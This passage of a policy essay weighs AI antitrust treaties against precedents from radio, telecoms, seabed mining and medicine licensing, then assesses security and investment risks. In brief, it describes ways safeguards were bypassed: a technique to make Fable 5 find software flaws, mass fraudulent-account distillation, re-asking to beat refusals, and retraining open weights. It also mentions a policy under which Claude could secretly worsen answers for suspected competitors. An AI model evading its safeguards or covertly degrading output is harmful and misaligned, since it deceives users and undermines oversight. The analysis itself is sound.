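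Britain, Germany and Japan then joined, but the US Senate has never approved the Convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law, and the Canadian firm The Metals Company applied for one through its US subsidiary. By then the Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts but had not agreed on rules for commercial mining.

The 1994 compromise shows that states with valuable technology may accept limits on concentration but reject a duty to share it. The compromise is imperfect evidence, because nobody was mining and the limits cost the companies nothing. The transfer duty might also have met less resistance if it had benefited ordinary customers rather than a competing mining company.

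### Licences for patented medicines

A patent gives a company a temporary monopoly on an invention. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, requires members to protect patents on medicines for at least 20 years from the date of application. But Article 31 lets a government issue a compulsory licence, which allows others to make a medicine without the patent owner's consent, provided the owner receives adequate payment.

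A government must normally try to negotiate with the patent owner first, but it can skip this step in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. Production must be mainly for the country's own market. The government can waive both requirements if a court or regulator has found that the owner acted anti-competitively.

Brazil used the system successfully in 2007. Merck was charging it $1.59 a pill for efavirenz, an HIV medicine, and offered a discount of 30 percent. Brazil issued a licence and imported a generic version from India for about 45 cents. For a patient taking one pill a day, the yearly saving compared with the original price was

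(1.59 − 0.45) × 365 = $416.

Brazil could turn to an Indian manufacturer because India had not granted patents on medicines themselves until 2005. In 2001, Roche had cut the price of another HIV medicine in Brazil by 40 percent after the government only threatened to issue a compulsory licence.

Companies and their home states have retaliated. After Thailand issued a licence for Abbott's HIV medicine Kaletra in 2007, the company withdrew its applications to sell several new medicines there. The United States put Thailand on a list of countries it considered especially weak at protecting intellectual property. Similarly, if a country seized access to one AI model, the developer could refuse to sell that country the next one.

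### Why so few countries have used export licences

Under the rule that production must serve mainly the domestic market, countries without a drug industry could issue a licence but had nobody to make the medicine. In 2003 WTO members agreed to let manufacturers abroad produce medicines for these countries under special licences, and this became a permanent part of TRIPS in 2017.

In its first two decades, this system delivered medicine to one country. Rwanda notified the WTO in July 2007 that it wanted an HIV medicine from the Canadian company Apotex. The first shipment arrived in September 2008, and a second followed a year later. Bolivia tried to use the system for a Covid-19 vaccine in 2021, but never received any doses from the Canadian company that hoped to make them.

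The procedure makes such orders unattractive to manufacturers. The importing country must specify the quantity it needs, and the exporter may make only that amount and must label it distinctively. A small order may not cover the cost of the legal work and a new production line. Defenders of the system reply that voluntary licences and price cuts have made export licences less necessary. That may be true of HIV medicines, which generic producers have supplied to many poor countries, but it was not true of vaccines for Bolivia.

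A patent licence also doesn't include everything a manufacturer needs to know. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its Covid-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic, but it did not teach other companies how to make the vaccine. Afrigen, a South African company, had to reproduce it from public information and announced its own laboratory version in early 2022. A licence for a closed AI model would be similarly incomplete unless it included the weights.

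### The Pandemic Agreement

After the unequal distribution of Covid-19 vaccines, the World Health Organization's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 to try to arrange supplies in advance. Participating manufacturers will aim to offer the organization 20 percent of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic emergency. They will donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices.

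A participating company that makes 500 million doses would set aside 100 million and donate at least 50 million of those. The agreement reserves this share of production for countries that might otherwise receive doses last. An AI treaty could similarly reserve a share of computing capacity, so that a dominant company could not respond to a shortage by cutting off only foreign customers.

In exchange, manufacturers would get quick access to samples and genetic data from dangerous viruses and bacteria. This bargain has a precedent. In 2007 Indonesia withheld bird flu samples because companies were using them to make vaccines it couldn't afford. Four years later, governments agreed on a system in which manufacturers sign contracts promising the World Health Organization some of their pandemic flu vaccine or other supplies. A company that signs is bound itself, so outsiders don't have to rely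 entirely on the company's home state.

The supply terms still depend on an annex that governments left for later negotiations and aimed to finish by May 2026. The agreement can't open for signature until they adopt the annex, and it takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it. Even then, manufacturers would have to supply doses only once they had signed contracts. The 20 percent share therefore couldn't have been relied on in a pandemic in 2026. Technology transfer remains voluntary. The United States left the negotiations in 2025 and has rejected the agreement.

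### Comparing the five cases

| Case | What companies controlled | What the rule required or allowed | Who resisted | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships' radio | Shore stations | A duty to exchange messages with any make of radio | Marconi, Britain and Italy, then American companies and the Senate | British shore stations opened by 1909, and the refusals had ended by 1912 |
| Telmex | Prices for calls into Mexico | Connection at prices based on cost | Mexico | Mexico changed its rules after five years, but Telmex stayed dominant at home |
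| General rules | Markets of any kind | Government action against monopolies and cartels | American business groups, wealthy countries and later many developing ones | No binding general rule took effect |
| Seabed mining | Mining technology | Limits on each country's sites and a duty to sell technology | The United States, Britain and West Germany | Governments cancelled the technology duty but kept limits on concentration |
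| Medicines | Patents and manufacturing knowledge | Permission to license patents, and later a plan to reserve supplies | Drug companies and the United States | Some countries got lower prices, but export licences were rarely used |

Only the radio and telephone treaties clearly forced better treatment of foreign customers. Medicine licences also helped, but mainly in countries that could make a generic version or buy one elsewhere. Intelsat doesn't test rules for a private company, because governments owned it.

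In both successes, the country holding out faced a penalty for refusing. American ships risked being ignored by foreign stations, and Mexico risked American tariffs. In contrast, the United States lost little by staying out of the seabed treaty because there was no mining industry to exclude it from. Restricting access to chipmaking equipment could put similar pressure on countries that refuse to join an AI treaty.

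The successful duties were also narrow and easy to check. It is easy to tell whether a station has accepted a message. Cost-based prices are harder to judge, but regulators had experience calculating them. Both duties left the technology with its owner, unlike the duty to sell seabed technology. Of the five possible AI duties described earlier, notice and non-discriminatory supply most resemble the successful ones, while compulsory licensing of model weights looks more like the seabed rule.

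It also helped that the home governments already had power over the companies. Britain could refuse Marconi a licence, and Mexico wrote the rules that Telmex used. The treaties gave these governments a reason to use that power. If an AI company became too strong for its own government to control, none of these precedents suggests that a treaty could restore control.

Five cases are too few to tell which of these conditions mattered most, especially since the two successes shared all of them. Both successes also concerned communication networks, where companies often gain from connecting to one another. Marconi's customers could reach more ships once its stations accepted German messages. An AI developer gains customers by serving Kenya, but that doesn't improve its service to Americans. The radio treaty also had help from Telefunken, a capable rival to Marconi, so it isn't evidence of what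 would happen if a monopolist had no such rival.

None of the treaties would have prevented an order like the one that cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. The radio convention largely exempted military stations, and the WTO agreements on services and patents contain security exceptions. In all five cases, governments were more willing to restrict companies than to give up their own power to act for national security.

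## Would mandated access or a world body create worse dangers?

A treaty against an AI monopoly could do more damage than the monopoly. A duty to supply AI might give attackers better tools. Compulsory licences might discourage companies from paying for the next model, and a world body with exclusive rights would itself be a monopoly. These objections are serious for some treaty designs and weak for others, but every binding rule faces the objection that the firm's home state can ignore it.

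### What a hostile user gains from each kind of access

If a company has to supply more customers, some of them may want to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. How much the duty helps them depends on the form of access:

| Form of access | What a hostile user can do | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for the public | Ask for harmful help, look for ways around the safeguards, and copy some of the model's skills | Yes, but the user keeps any skills already copied |
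| Supervised access for vetted users | Use a model with fewer safeguards, or share the login | Yes, but the user keeps any software flaws already found |
| Released weights | Remove the safeguards, retrain the model, run it in secret and pass it on | No |

Hosted access lets a developer fix mistakes after release. Before the June export order, Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks this technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. A treaty that promised foreign ministries complete secrecy could prevent Anthropic from keeping their data.

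Shutting out a determined user is harder. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may not look suspicious. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security, an online journal. In September, American security agencies said that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026).

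Anthropic's regional restrictions already barred the three developers. A duty to serve a hospital in Kenya would therefore give a well-organized attacker little that it can't already get, as long as the company could still check its customers' identities.

Supervised access carries more risk because vetted users get more capable tools. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, for example, gives verified cybersecurity defenders more help than ordinary customers get. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends a similar arrangement for scientists but notes that users can share logins, oversight varies between institutions, and identity checks don't reveal intentions.

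An unauthorized group gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April, partly because one member was a contractor for the company, Fortune (2026) reported. The group had apparently not used the model for cyberattacks.

Suppose each vetted organization has a 0.5 percent chance a year of letting an outsider in, and that these failures are independent. With 150 organizations, the chance of at least one leak is

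1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰ = 0.53.

Adding one cybersecurity agency from each of forty countries would raise it from 53 to 61 percent. That increase may be worth accepting if those agencies can protect their countries' hospitals and banks, especially since the developer can close a leak once it notices one.

Nobody can recall model weights once they are released. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company was able to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but it cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Users have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

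Attackers may not even need to retrain a model to get past its refusals. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks in the institute's tests, so the testers asked again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that only well-resourced attackers can run and retrain the largest open models themselves. But using one through a hosting service can be cheap. At advertised prices, an attempt at a long simulated attack cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, which got further.

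Developers can make some open models safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of hazardous biology. One filtering method used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. It is less clear whether this would work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

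### Does withholding a model still help?

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that freely available models have made it largely pointless to withhold advanced hacking abilities. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the danger a release adds to that from tools people already have. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model when the company tested it on practical biological knowledge, but that other open models did about as well. Its release may therefore have added little risk.

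The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small additions to risk can accumulate. If each release raises the yearly risk of a serious attack by 2 percent of its previous level, 20 releases will raise it by 49 percent, even though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

A delay before attackers get equivalent models also gives defenders time to repair their software, but only if the defenders have access to the closed model. In mid-2026 the UK institute found that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at 6 to 7 months in October. If attackers will have an equivalent after six months, a bank that waits five months for access has one month to prepare. The security argument is therefore strong against compulsory release of the weights, but it supports early supervised access for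 foreign defenders.

A compulsory licence for a single operator falls between these two options. The operator can monitor users and install new safeguards, but if someone stole its copy of the model, that would be as irreversible as publishing the weights.

### Would a duty to share discourage investment?

Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model that earns $2 billion over the next 12 months, before training costs, and then becomes obsolete. Its return is 100 percent. Now suppose the company has to license the model after *d* months, and competition from the licensed operator removes all its profit except for a fee that replaces a fraction *f* of what it loses. The return becomes

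(d + f(12 − d)) / 6 − 1.

| When the licence begins | Return with no fee | Return if the fee replaces half the lost profit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −100 percent | 0 |
| After three months | −50 percent | 25 percent |
| After six months | 0 | 50 percent |

Many models fail, which makes the objection stronger. If half of all training runs produce nothing useful, each success has to earn $2 billion to cover its own cost and that of one failure. Without a licence, the company would then just break even, and every licence in the table would make it expect a loss. A regulator who looked only at the successful model would see a 100 percent return and might wrongly conclude that the company could afford to share it.

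One solution is to limit the licence to the customers who need it. A licence that covers only countries with 20 percent of the company's customers, begins after three months and carries no fee would cost the company $300 million and reduce the return on a successful model from 100 to 70 percent. Requiring the company to supply foreign customers on the same terms as others would usually cost it even less, because it could keep charging its price and would not have to hand over its weights.

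Today's market also suggests that developers don't need a long period of protection. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index, yet investors have continued to pay for larger training runs. A monopolist that had to license each model after a year would have three times that long before facing competition from it.

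This comparison has two weaknesses. Many customers stay with a leading developer after an open model catches up, so the developer's profits last longer than four months. Investors may also accept losses now because they hope their company will eventually dominate the market, and a treaty would reduce that potential payoff.

The free licences AT&T had to grant in 1956 led to more innovation by other companies, but they covered patents AT&T already had, so they aren't evidence of how much a company would invest if it knew it would have to share its future models. People who think AI is advancing too quickly might welcome less investment, though lower investment could also mean less spending on safety.

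### A world body would be a monopoly too

A treaty that only required developers to supply AI would leave several of them free to compete, so a hospital that disliked its supplier could look for another. The Forethought plan for a joint project would prevent this competition because members would ban frontier training outside the project. A country that left and trained its own frontier model without permission would lose AI-related trade with every member.

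No antitrust authority could break up this project. Its members could change the treaty, but the United States would have enough votes to block any amendment. Forethought's draft makes its terms interim and requires permanent ones within five years of AGI's arrival, or by 2045 if that comes first. Intelsat's members used a similar arrangement to reduce American control. But a country that controlled most of the project in practice might be much stronger after five years of AGI and have little reason to accept a smaller role.

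Companies could also capture an international body meant to oversee them. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation in the summer of 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three want a single US-led body that would set standards, certify companies and restrict access to dangerous models.

Such a body could protect the public and still favour the companies that helped design it. If certification cost $50 million, it would take 0.5 percent of revenue from a developer with revenue of $10 billion, but half from a newcomer with revenue of $100 million. Limiting the rules to the most powerful models, as the three executives propose, would spare most small companies this cost, but not one about to challenge the leaders.

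Anthropic is already drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for rating the severity of techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. One of its four criteria is how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do. Fable's June problem would score low on this, since every model Anthropic tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic's evidence here was good, but a company with weak evidence would have the same reason to call its problem minor. The world body would therefore need its own testers, and enough money to keep them from leaving for the companies they inspect.

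*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes specialized internal auditors and a separate team to estimate catastrophic risks, independent of the people who manage them. It also recommends plans for responding to stolen weights and to attempts by insiders to seize power. These measures would help against careless managers, but less so if the strongest member could hire and fire the auditors, so the auditors should be able to report to every member government.

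### More time or more scrutiny?

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski argues that centralizing access for the sake of safety is itself dangerous. He takes the threats of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but he fears a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may study the best models and what research to allow.

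Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly make Claude's answers worse for users who seemed to be training competing models. The company reversed it after researchers objected. He thinks the deeper problem was that Anthropic believed it had the right to decide. He compares safety to medicine and aviation, which improved because many people could find mistakes and challenge accepted ideas.

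Konwinski is writing about private companies, but a world body with exclusive rights would have the same power over researchers. MacAskill would reply that only a project with no close rivals can safely pause to fix a flaw, and he thinks pauses of even a few months at a time could be very valuable.

The disagreement is partly about whether more time or more people would catch more mistakes. Suppose each research team has a 5 percent chance a month of finding a certain flaw:

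- Three teams inside a monopoly, with 12 months to look, would miss it 0.95³⁶ = 16 percent of the time.
- Thirty independent teams, with two months before the next model appears, would miss it 0.95⁶⁰ = 5 percent of the time.
- The three teams would do better than the thirty if they had 24 months, missing it only 0.95⁷² = 2.5 percent of the time.

Real teams often use similar methods and miss the same flaws, which reduces the advantage of having thirty teams. Finding a flaw also helps only if someone fixes it or withholds the model.

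A monopoly can also pause only as long as its lead lasts. MacAskill suggests a training run 3 or 10 times as large. If the cost of matching a given model keeps halving every eight months, a rival that kept spending at the old level would need about 13 months to match the smaller run and 27 months to match the larger. Rivals that spent more or copied the project's answers would catch up sooner. Runs of these sizes would also make AI advance faster at first, which MacAskill would accept in exchange for more control later.

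If AI improves slowly, this bargain looks poor, because the world would have accepted the dangers of a monopoly to gain time it didn't need. MacAskill and Hadshar themselves say that "not much" may happen after someone builds AGI, since bottlenecks could slow progress and competitors could soon catch up.

Konwinski's alternative is a well-funded research commons, where scientists from many institutions would have large computers and access to the best models. He admits that it could not match the largest companies' budgets, so it would depend on those companies for that access. The commons could find the companies' mistakes, but it would have no power to delay them.

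Mandated access and a world body are partly compatible. A treaty that created a joint project could give outside researchers supervised access that the project's managers could not withdraw without an independent review. Thirty teams would then have 12 months, although each would be another possible source of leaks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) suggests another compromise, in which less capable models stay open and only frontier weights remain closed.

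### What would make the home state obey?

A government that cares only about costs will obey a treaty if

p × S > C,

where C is the yearly cost of complying, S is the yearly cost of the sanction, and p is the chance that other countries actually impose it.

In the earlier example, a worldwide price cap cost the monopolist's home state $510 million a year overall. If that state expects sanctions only a quarter of the time, they must cost it more than $2 billion a year to make complying worthwhile. If a tenth of the value of its exports is profit, other countries would have to reduce those exports by about $20 billion a year. A large market such as the European Union could do that, but the $21 million a year that Antigua could impose on the United States would be far too little.

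Tariffs are even less likely to work when the home state thinks its security is at stake. MacAskill lists stronger threats that other countries could make to get the United States to share control of AGI. Besides withholding chips and chipmaking machines, they could supply China, close their markets to American AI, or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. He also includes cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war.

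MacAskill thinks many of these threats are unlikely now but would become more plausible if countries expected to lose all their power to whoever built AGI first. He also argues that a modest request may not need a very credible threat, which supports asking for a narrow duty of supply. But a treaty that depended on threats of war would be more dangerous than most of the monopolies it could prevent, and supplying China to punish Washington could speed up the race he wants to slow.

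Members could make a smaller sanction work by making it nearly certain. Large markets could require a dominant company to leave a deposit, which an arbitration panel would pay to foreign customers if they were cut off in breach of the treaty. If payment were certain, a loss of just over $510 million a year would be enough to deter the home state in the price example, provided it cared about the company's losses as much as its own. The company would also have a reason to lobby its government against cutting off foreigners. But the deposit would not stop a government that considered cutting them off worth the money.

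Investors might add some pressure. After the June export order, Bove wrote that the risk of another government shutdown could hinder Anthropic's plan to sell shares. But the sale went ahead in November at a very high valuation, so investors don't seem to have considered the risk very serious.

Some rules could still be useful despite these limits. If a treaty had required Anthropic to consider foreign banks fairly in April, the US government might have had little reason to object. But most of the affected countries had no sanction that would have reversed the government's own June order within the 18 days it lasted.

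A duty to follow a fair procedure would burden the home state less than a duty to sell. It could require a government to give detailed written reasons for cutting off foreign customers (the June letter contained none), limit the order to the actual danger, and review it within a week. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The rule would also have to cover private requests, because a government that had to justify its formal orders would have more reason to make informal requests instead. According to a Politico report that Bove cites, the administration also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily.
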